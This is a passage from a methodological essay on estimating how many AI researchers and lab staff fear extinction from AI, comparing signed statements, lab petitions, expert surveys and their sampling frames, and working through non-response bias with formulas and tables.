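The posts are far less useful for estimating a share. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* cites a count of LinkedIn profiles that put the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about 26,000 that July. If only one in a hundred thought AI might well kill everyone, that would be about 260 people, nearly thirty times as many as are on Zeteo's list. "Many" could mean fifty people, and the remarks about "many researchers" and "a great many" colleagues have the same weakness as Anna Wang's remark about her peers.

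These people were not speaking independently either. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and Wolfe was replying to Hubinger. All three, along with Nanda, had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Adding up the signatures, the September posts and the Palisade videos will therefore count some people two or three times.

Retelling also distorted the numbers. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined two people's claims. Coxon gave no percentage in the sentence about the end of the decade that set off the replies. The 10% was Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years, to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4%, so on that assumption the headline more than doubled the figure, and it also attributed it to the wrong person. The 4% is only a rough guide, because Hubinger said "more than"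 10% and may not think the risk is evenly spread. Chen's own summary, just below the headline, separates the two claims.

### Signed statements

A signed statement is stricter than a quote collection because everyone endorses the same words, so no compiler can pick the most alarming sentence out of a long interview. If the organisers restrict who may sign, it may also be possible to count the eligible people who didn't. Four statements have figured most in arguments about what AI experts believe.

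| Statement | What signers endorsed | Does the text mention extinction? | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No, though it warns of losing control of civilisation | Open to anyone |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Making the reduction of extinction risk a global priority | Yes | Experts and public figures |
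| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Yes, as one concern among several | Open to anyone |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for international work on tools to pace automated AI development | No | Employees of leading AI companies |

FLI organised the pause letter, which more than 30,000 people signed. The letter asked for a specific action, so the signatures are evidence for the last of the five claims, that experts want something done. They are weaker evidence that the signers feared extinction, because the letter also warned about propaganda and job losses, either of which could be a reason to sign. Not signing doesn't prove a lack of fear either, because a researcher who was terrified of superintelligence might have refused if a six-month pause seemed useless.

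The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement expresses the worry most directly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it is hard to think of a document that better refutes the idea that the worry is a fringe one. The statement is short and recommends no policy, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it. But that also means we can learn little from a signature about how likely the signer thinks extinction is, since even someone who put the chance at 1% could sign sincerely. We also can't use the names to estimate what share of experts agree without knowing how many people the organisers approached and how many declined. Some signers, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, would not belong in a count of AI researchers.

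The superintelligence statement, also from FLI, contained the strongest demand of the four. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not, though both had signed the sentence about extinction. They may not have changed their minds about the danger, because whether people sign depends at least as much on what a statement calls for as on what they fear. Someone can think that superintelligence might kill everyone and still believe that a ban would fail, give the lead to somebody worse, or ruin their company.

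### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is the only one of the four statements with a population that someone could plausibly count. Its signatories agreed that there is a "real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI automates AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

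The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted it to be possible to slow down later, in case the technology got ahead of the people building it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Yet ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported the opposite in its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

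The letter's wording was deliberately vague. The blogger thezvi admires it for asking people to endorse only preparation and for leaving out the full scale of the threat, which allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI dislikes it for much the same reason. He suspects that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while signers meant machines that replace humanity. Both men seem to be right about how the text works. Its vagueness attracted signatures but made each one less informative.

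The comments that some signers added bear this out. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Laura Weidinger of Google began from the possibility that AI will be "as transformational as electricity", a comparison that someone who sees AI as a normal technology might make. All three endorsed the same request, but only Gao's comment expresses a fear of extinction, so counting Ball and Weidinger as afraid of it would be a guess.

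Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. An employee who signed was therefore not defying the company. Even so, a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signature list from 28 July shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, chose to remain anonymous. If that many people hid their names on a petition their bosses had approved, others probably would not sign at all.

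### What share of staff signed

On the evening of 28 July Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at three companies by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduced the results:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
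| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The LinkedIn staff counts are not very reliable. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart updated twelve days before the letter appeared, gives the company roughly 4,500 employees, less than half as many as LinkedIn. On that count, 7.8% of OpenAI's staff signed. The chart's figure may have been slightly out of date, because Fortune (2026) had reported the same 4,500 in March, along with a plan to reach about 8,000 during the year. At 8,000, the share would be 4.4%. A fair estimate for OpenAI is therefore between 4% and 8%. LinkedIn profiles seem to overstate its staff considerably, perhaps because people don't update them when they leave. If they overstated Anthropic's staff by as much, Anthropic's share would be about 23% instead of 10%. That is only a guess, but it shows how much the share depends on the staff count used.

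For Google the error is probably in the opposite direction, making the share too high. The signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, but the denominator of about 10,000 can only be DeepMind or something close to it. Trask left out Meta, where 62 people had signed by then.

These shares are minimums for agreement with the request. Some employees will not have seen the letter on its first day, and by 2 August Willison found 1,324 signatures, 17% more than the 1,134 on 28 July. The 4% also excludes anyone who agreed but disliked petitions, feared publicity or thought the text too weak to be worth signing. A few may have signed without much conviction because their chief executive had, which would make the minimum slightly too high, but the signers also included some of Anthropic's harshest critics, such as Coxon.

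A minimum this low is consistent with almost any true level of support. Only a high minimum is informative. In November 2023 about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman, whom it had just fired. Whatever the other 70 thought, the letter showed that most of the staff were on that side, or at least were willing to say so with their shares in the company at stake. The pacing letter covers a far smaller share of staff. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, nevertheless told Nolan that it reflected "such strong consensus", and Nanda was glad that "this is consensus across labs". Those remarks describe the senior signatories better than the staff as a whole. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief science officer of Anthropic all signed, although picking those three posts after seeing who had signed is slight cherry-picking.

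The 4% is a share of employees, not of experts. The 28 July signers included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, as well as some of the best-known researchers in the field. The organisers invited employees in general, so dividing by all staff gives the right share for employees. Calculating the share of researchers would require counting only researchers, both among the signers and in the companies, but many signers gave no job title.

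## Who counts as an expert: choosing the population

Petition organisers can accept a recruiter's signature and let readers decide whether recruiters count as experts. Survey researchers have to decide beforehand, because they need a list of people to invite. Only people on that list, the sampling frame, can affect the result, so the choice of frame partly determines the result.

Researchers have defined experts in very different ways. The UCL team wrote to people who had posted papers on arXiv, an online repository popular with researchers in companies as well as universities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, combined four groups, from conference-goers to the most-cited authors. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked only people who worked on long-term risks from AI. O’Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey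 of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 "AI experts".

| Survey | Who was eligible | Invited | Whom the frame leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors | 549 | Most ordinary AI researchers outside Greece |
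| Etzioni, 2016 | Fellows of the AAAI | 193 | Nearly everyone early in a career |
| ESPAI, 2016 and 2022 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 1,634 in 2016, about 4,300 in 2022 | People who publish elsewhere or not at all |
| Bensinger, 2021 | People researching long-term AI topics at a few organisations, and some who had recently left OpenAI | About 117 | Nearly all AI researchers |
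| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | About 20,000 | People who publish elsewhere or not at all |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of arXiv papers in four AI categories, January 2020 to February 2024 | 99,516 | People who post no papers there |
| AAAI, 2025 | Members of the society | 475 answered | Researchers who never joined |
| Pew, 2025 | People classed as AI experts | 1,013 answered | Depends on the rule for classing someone as an expert |

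(The 2022 figure for ESPAI is worked out from its 738 respondents and its response rate of 17%.)

A headline could call any of these groups "AI experts". Pew's experts were more optimistic about AI than the public and, like the public, wanted more regulation. A reader should ask how those experts were chosen before repeating that as a finding about the field. Even "AI researcher" is a broad label. About 75% of the UCL respondents said that their job mostly involved AI and 20% said "somewhat", but 32 people said "not at all". They were surveyed because they were listed as authors on a paper in the right category.

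Katja Grace criticised the UCL frame in the AI Impacts FAQ, saying that the researchers had chosen the population themselves and had not been transparent about it. Researchers chose the population for every survey in the table, including hers. On transparency, the UCL team's 2026 paper gives the categories and dates and explains that invitees were drawn at random from the team's full list of authors. The more important difference is that Grace's frame covers people whose work was accepted by competitive venues, while the UCL frame covers anyone who studies or applies AI and posts a paper about it.

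Widening a survey's sampling frame doesn't always change its results. In 2023 Grace's team added four venues to the original two and found that respondents from the original two, who made up 58% of the sample, had very similar opinions to the whole. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round, also covers people who had published at top AI venues. But all six venues in the 2023 survey attract much the same sort of researcher. Larger differences appear between groups that formed for different reasons.

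### One questionnaire, four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at FHI, sent the same questionnaire to each of their four groups. The first had attended the philosophy conference that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. They mostly did no technical work and often doubted grand claims about progress in AI, and about 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web. The second group had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted in Oxford in December 2012. They mostly did technical work, but were committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. The third group were members of the Greek association, which admitted only published AI researchers. The last group was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft search engine.

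They asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is an easier standard than ESPAI's. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The two worst were "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Answered | On balance bad (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
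|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded from the bottom row that "the experts" put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, but more than two thirds of the answers came from the two conference groups. Weighted by number of answers, the published figures for an extremely bad outcome average about 22% among the conference-goers and about 7% among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. If each group had been weighted by the number of people invited, the overall figure for an extremely bad outcome would have been about 12% instead of 18%. None of these figures represents AI experts in general, because the profession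 isn't made up of these groups in any of these proportions.

Müller and Bostrom describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That doesn't fit very well with their remark that most people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. I suspect it matters more that the two groups with high figures had both chosen to attend events about the nature or the future of AI.

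The same groups differed little on timing. The general intelligence group's median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the other three medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The choice of whom to survey can therefore affect the answers to some questions much more than others.

The groups were so small that one Greek respondent switching from 0% to 100% would have raised that group's mean by nearly four points. The difference between the Greeks' 6% and the most-cited authors' 8% is therefore too small to be meaningful. Both figures are close to the 9% mean among the thousands of published authors who answered ESPAI's similar question a decade later, which is some reason to think they weren't a fluke.

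### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

The 2016 dispute about experts and AI risk began with a survey of a much more clearly defined group. In March of that year, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The society gives that title for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years, so almost anyone would call its Fellows experts.

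The survey's only question, which AI Impacts reproduces, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" It used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 80 Fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose "more than 25 years" and 20 chose "never".

Etzioni added the last two groups together. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, repeated the resulting 92.5%, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* said that 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Etzioni used that phrase for anything more than 25 years away, but it did not appear in any of the four options. The subtitle of his article went further, claiming that few of "the people who should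 really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had asked respondents only about a date and inferred their views on whether AI threatens humanity. They argued that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Even Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence was Etzioni's target, thought the dates in his own surveys were if anything too early.

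They also argued that Etzioni's results were consistent with Bostrom's. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought even human-level machines were more than 25 years away, so one would expect senior researchers to think superintelligence was more than 25 years away too. FHI reports that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell found the two sets of results similar.

Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about harm. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered his survey gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or worse. This is a fair reply to the claim that few experts see a threat, but it is weaker than it sounds because only 29 of those authors answered, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. An outcome can also be bad on balance without being close to extinction.

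Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also have been a stretch, because the 75% only expected it to arrive at some point, which is a weaker belief than thinking it inevitable. The category "more than 25 years" had no upper end, and one Fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

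Etzioni apologised only for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he continued to defend the poll as "unique data". His view of the risk was closer to his critics' than his headline was. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a horizon of 50 or 100 years or more, but he objected to the idea that it was urgent.

Etzioni polled a well-defined group of experts, and a respectable share of them answered, but his conclusion didn't follow from their answers. The poll is decent evidence of when AAAI Fellows in 2016 expected superintelligence to arrive, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how many of them were worried.

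### People who work on the risk

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, chose a population at the other extreme. In May 2021 he sent two questions to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the questions on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics. About 117 people received them, and 44 answered.

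Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first question the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and in the second AI systems that didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. ESPAI's median was 5% on three of its four questions, so the specialists' figures look four to six times as high.

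The wording explains some of that gap, though nobody knows how much. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still drastically worse than it might have been, and such a future would count in Bensinger's survey but not in ESPAI's. ESPAI is broader in another respect, because most of its questions cover any outcome of advanced AI, while Bensinger's cover only particular causes. The fairest comparison is probably between Bensinger's second question and ESPAI's question about human inability to control AI, which had a median of 10%. The specialists' figure for Bensinger's question is three times as high.

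Much of the rest presumably comes from who was surveyed. Few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so most people who work on AI risk already take it seriously. We therefore can't use their median answer to judge how common the worry is among AI researchers. They could still be right, since they may also have thought about the risk more than anyone else.

Other specialists have given much lower numbers. Karger and colleagues, whose 2022 results Grace and colleagues cite, asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk and 3% among experts on AI, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Their question was narrower than Bensinger's because it covered only extinction and had a deadline. Still, the results suggest that "risk experts", like "AI experts", are not a single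 population.

Bensinger's respondents also disagreed with each other. One gave about 2% for both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would put more than a 10% chance on something close to the first question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. The sample is small, and opinions may have shifted in four years, but Bensinger seems to have overestimated how worried his field was, even though it was small and he knew it well. That is a reason to be cautious about remarks on what "many of my colleagues" believe.

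Even this small frame had blurred edges. At OpenAI the questions went into an 85-person chat channel with a request that only people who fitted the description should reply, and the figure of 117 includes a guess at how many did fit. None of the respondents gave DeepMind as their employer. (Seventeen of the 44 gave no affiliation at all, so some may have worked there.)

### An audience that chose itself

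About 180 people came to the Harvard event in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, analyses the answers of the 89 who filled in a survey both before and after the talk. The survey had no sampling frame, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Thirteen were retired, and 45 worked outside academia, about half of them in non-scientific jobs.

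This audience's mean answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers. The Harvard version included the assumption that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have pushed answers up. It also offered seven bands instead of a blank space, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its band. Using midpoints can't explain the whole gap, because 57% of the audience chose a band starting at 40% or higher. Their mean must therefore have been at least 22.8%, even if everyone else had meant zero.

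Another question on the same survey is better for comparing populations, because Kestin and Soares copied it exactly from the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. AI advanced a great deal between these surveys, which may account for some of the difference. Still, someone reporting what "people at Harvard" think could have found either 40% or 93%, depending on the group surveyed.

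People who said they knew the arguments well arrived with about the same estimates as people who said they knew them less well, so the survey doesn't suggest that the audience was so worried because it knew little about AI. Both groups were interested enough in a book with that title to spend an evening on it.

This audience is obviously not a sample of AI researchers. People who attend a conference on general intelligence or join an email list about AI safety have also selected themselves by interest, but the problem is milder and harder to spot because they include real experts.

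### Who is missing from lists of authors

ESPAI and the UCL survey avoid that problem by finding people through their publications. Most people who write AI papers do so for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction, so a list of authors has no obvious tilt towards worry or calm. But it leaves out anyone who doesn't publish.

The most important group missing from these surveys is AI company staff who no longer publish. ESPAI invites people who have published at one of its venues in the past year, so a researcher who joins a company and stops writing papers soon stops being invited. The UCL survey's window of just over four years would include some of these people, if their email addresses still worked. Even so, 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that company secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers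 as more of the field moves into industry.

Choosing people for their knowledge of risk instead of their technical papers doesn't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which usually questions a panel of experts over several rounds. To qualify, its 272 experts needed at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications. Only nine (4%) of those who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

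These surveys don't show whether the missing staff are more or less worried than the authors. In the UCL survey, respondents in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They might have a commercial reason to think so, or they might know the systems better. Either way, their answers are a poor guide to opinion at the few companies that build the most advanced models.

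The error from leaving a group out of a sampling frame equals the missing fraction of the field multiplied by the difference in views between the people outside the frame and those inside it. Suppose a frame covers 80% of a field, and 38% of the people in the frame see at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. If 68% of the missing fifth share that view, the figure for the whole field is 44%, and if only 8% do, it is 32%. In both cases the error is 0.2 times 30 points, or 6 points.

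So even if the missing fifth held very different views, including them could not turn a common worry into a rare one. This is reassuring for claims about AI researchers as a whole, but not for claims about the people who build the most advanced systems, because most of those people are missing.

Researchers who don't write in English are the other large gap. The UCL survey was offered only in English, to people who had published in English. Among respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China, yet Britain is unlikely to have more AI researchers than China. Similarly, 79% of the Delphi study's respondents who gave a region came from North America or Europe, and 8% came from Asia.

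One finding hints at which way this might bias the results. AI Impacts found in 2023 that respondents with a first degree from Asia gave higher median probabilities for extinction-level outcomes than the sample as a whole, and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. If researchers who publish only in Chinese or Japanese think the same way, the surveys understate concern. But these respondents had all published at leading international venues, and many may have moved abroad, so their views could easily differ from those of colleagues who did neither.

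## Who answers, and how many answers are enough

Surveys usually miss far more people because they don't reply than because they weren't on the contact list. Katja Grace's team emailed 20,066 researchers for the 2023 ESPAI, and 17,288 did not answer. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, and its results leave out more than 95,000 of them. If the people who didn't reply hold different views from those who did, the published percentages are wrong, an error known as non-response bias. Nobody can measure this bias directly without the missing answers, but one can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result, then look for signs that it was that strong.

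### What counts as a response

Grace and colleagues report a response rate of 15% for their 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, but Grace puts it at 4% in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025. Both UCL figures are correct, because people drop out at several stages of a survey and the two counts were taken at different stages.

| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
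| Emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL team's 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey, while Grace's 4% includes only the responses the team analysed, which had to be complete and have a "yes" on the consent form. For Grace's own survey, AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question, so the results include more people than finished. It also excludes the 1,607 email addresses that didn't work, which gives a response rate of 15% (2,778 of 18,459). Including them would give 14% (2,778 of 20,066).

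When Grace compares her 15% response rate with UCL's 4%, she uses a fairly generous count for her own survey and the strictest available count for UCL's. Her survey still did better whenever both are counted the same way, with about twice UCL's rate for people who opened the survey and two and a half times its rate for people who finished.

Neither rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The UCL team notes that Bao and her co-authors got 8% from AI scientists. These comparisons are a fair defence of the teams' competence, but they don't make the answers representative, since most surveys of busy professionals could share the same bias.

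### How large the bias would have to be

A researcher counts as "concerned" here if they give an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents were concerned, depending on the question, and we can use 40% as a round figure. The correction is the same as for quotations in the press. If concerned people were twice as likely as others to answer, the ratio of 40 to 60 among respondents becomes 20 to 60 in the field, so the true share is 25%.

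In general, if a share *q* of respondents is concerned, and concerned people are *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else, then

true share = *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this to a survey in which 15% of the people invited reply and 40% of those who reply are concerned. The last two columns give the response rates that each value of *r* would require.

| *r* | True share concerned | Concerned people who answered | Others who answered |
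|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 10% | 60% | 10% |

A fairly small difference in willingness to answer moves the result down by nine points or up by ten, so nobody should quote 40% as the share of the whole field. But the worry could be rare across the field only if the difference were very large. For the true share to be 10%, six in ten concerned researchers must have answered the email, compared with one in ten of the other researchers.

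The UCL finding on priority is about as robust. In that survey, existential risk was the greatest worry in 3.4% of answers. Even if people with that worry were only a third as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be just under 10%.

If we assume nothing about *r*, a 15% response rate means the true share of concerned researchers could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The concerned respondents make up 6% of everyone invited (40% of 15%), and the 85% who didn't respond could all be unconcerned or all be concerned. That range is too wide to settle any argument about how common the worry is. A higher response rate narrows it, but even at 60% the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. To get a more useful answer, we have to judge how large *r* is likely to be.

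### The argument over 15 percent

In January 2024, two readers argued about the survey's response rate in the comments on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that takes AI risk seriously. The critic, lilly, thought that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Lilly pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%, and was "not inclined to update very much" on a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly was part of the movement and admitted to wanting to believe the results, which makes the criticism more persuasive.

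Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, replied by asking how large the bias would have to be. He estimated that concerned people would have to be about three times as likely to answer as others (the formula gives 2.7) for a true share of 20% to appear as 40%. He found that implausible, because the invitation was about progress in AI and even the largest differences in response rates between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were only about 1.5-fold. He expected a researcher's opinion about risk to affect response rates no more than that, so the true share might be 30% or 50%.

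Christiano also argued that if an opinion only indirectly related to the invitation could double someone's chance of answering, then many other opinions and traits should too, and they can't all affect one decision that much. This argument is reasonable for incidental opinions but less convincing for a survey about the future of AI, since people who think talk of human-level machines is nonsense have an obvious reason to delete the email. Christiano acknowledged that his estimate came from a general sense of how strong such effects tend to be, because he hadn't seen research that would help measure this one.

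Grace asked lilly where the impression that many researchers were unconcerned came from, and why it was a less biased source than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two friends who were computer science professors, one of whom had said the results didn't match what colleagues said. This is much weaker evidence than a survey with a 15% response rate, because people choose their friends and colleagues, and nobody counts the ones who keep quiet. But the survey's low response rate could still bias its results.

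The medical journals' thresholds are sensible for editors who must choose among many papers, but they don't help a reader decide what to believe when every large survey of AI researchers falls far below them. Lilly's objection is a strong reason not to report 38% to 51% as the share of AI researchers who are concerned, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the concern is more than a fringe view. The share would still be 18% if the threefold effect that Christiano found implausible were real.

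### Did concerned researchers flock to the survey?

In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to think that *r* is small. The first is that recipients mostly didn't know what they would be asked. The emails gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They did link to earlier rounds of the survey and give some of the researchers' names and affiliations, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed that risk would come up. In 2022 Grace had tried different logos on the invitations, including that of MIRI, which is well known for its alarm about AI. All the combinations got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders.

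She says this wasn't a careful experiment, and it has another weakness. A MIRI logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics, which would leave the response rate unchanged but make the respondents more worried on average. Ruling that out would require comparing the answers under each logo as well as the number of replies.

The Grace survey also let people read three pages before answering anything, and the third page mentioned human extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering a question. Even if all 492 were unconcerned researchers who disliked what they saw, including them would lower the concerned share from 40% to 34%. Any bias in the survey must therefore come mostly from people who never opened it, and they had only the email to judge it by.

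Grace also cites payment in the survey's defence. In 2023 her team offered $50 to a pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, so the $50 worked out at nearly $190 an hour. Payment should bring in some people who don't care about the subject, because the money gives them a reason to answer. The UCL team paid nothing and sent two reminders, while Grace's team sent at least four.

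But $50 means more to a graduate student than to a well-paid engineer, so payment may have skewed the sample towards universities. Lilly suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and offering them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. In the FAQ, Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that her team could do more, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. That would be a better test than any she has reported, because it would bring in some people who don't normally respond.

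### What people did once they had started

In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that even if the people whose answers are missing were always the least concerned, the medians would stay at 5%. Under the same assumption, the share who are concerned would fall from 40% to about 36%.

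This defence is weaker for the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished. If everyone who dropped out was unconcerned, a result of 40% among those who finished would fall to 29% among all respondents.

Grace also treats the low drop-out rate as a sign that the questions about extinction didn't keep people from starting the survey. If many researchers had stayed away because of such questions, she argues, more of those who started should have quit when they reached them. This is only modest evidence, because someone who is ten minutes into a survey and expects $50 for it has a good reason to finish, even if they think the questions are silly. Tim van Erven took part even though he thought the questions about extinction were baseless speculation, but he might have ignored the invitation if he had known they were coming.

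### Which groups answered less

Grace's team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see whether the two groups were similar. Few surveys of experts allow such a comparison. Pew Research Center (2025) drew its 1,013 American AI experts from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and left their answers unweighted because no definitive source describes the full population of such experts.

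The largest difference was among people who worked in industry, who were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Women answered at about 66% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

If one group responds less often than others, this distorts the result only if that group also has different views. On the questions about extinction, the median answer was 5% both in industry and in universities. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about 10% of the researchers and about 7% of the respondents. Even if the concerned share were 20 points lower among women than among men, raising women's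 share of respondents to 10% would have lowered the total by only 0.6 points.

Respondents who earned their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction-level outcomes than others did, so the low response from Asia probably makes the survey understate concern slightly.

All this is good evidence against a bias from age, sex, seniority or employer, but it can't rule out one from people's opinions. Two professors of the same age, at the same university and with the same number of citations may differ about whether the future of AI is worth 16 minutes of their time, and no public record will show that difference.

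### People who had barely thought about the subject

Grace's best defence is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of an extinction-level outcome as all respondents, 5%. When her team asked how much thought they had given the subject, this group chose one of the two lowest answers, "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (for people who had discussed it a few times). People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm about it.

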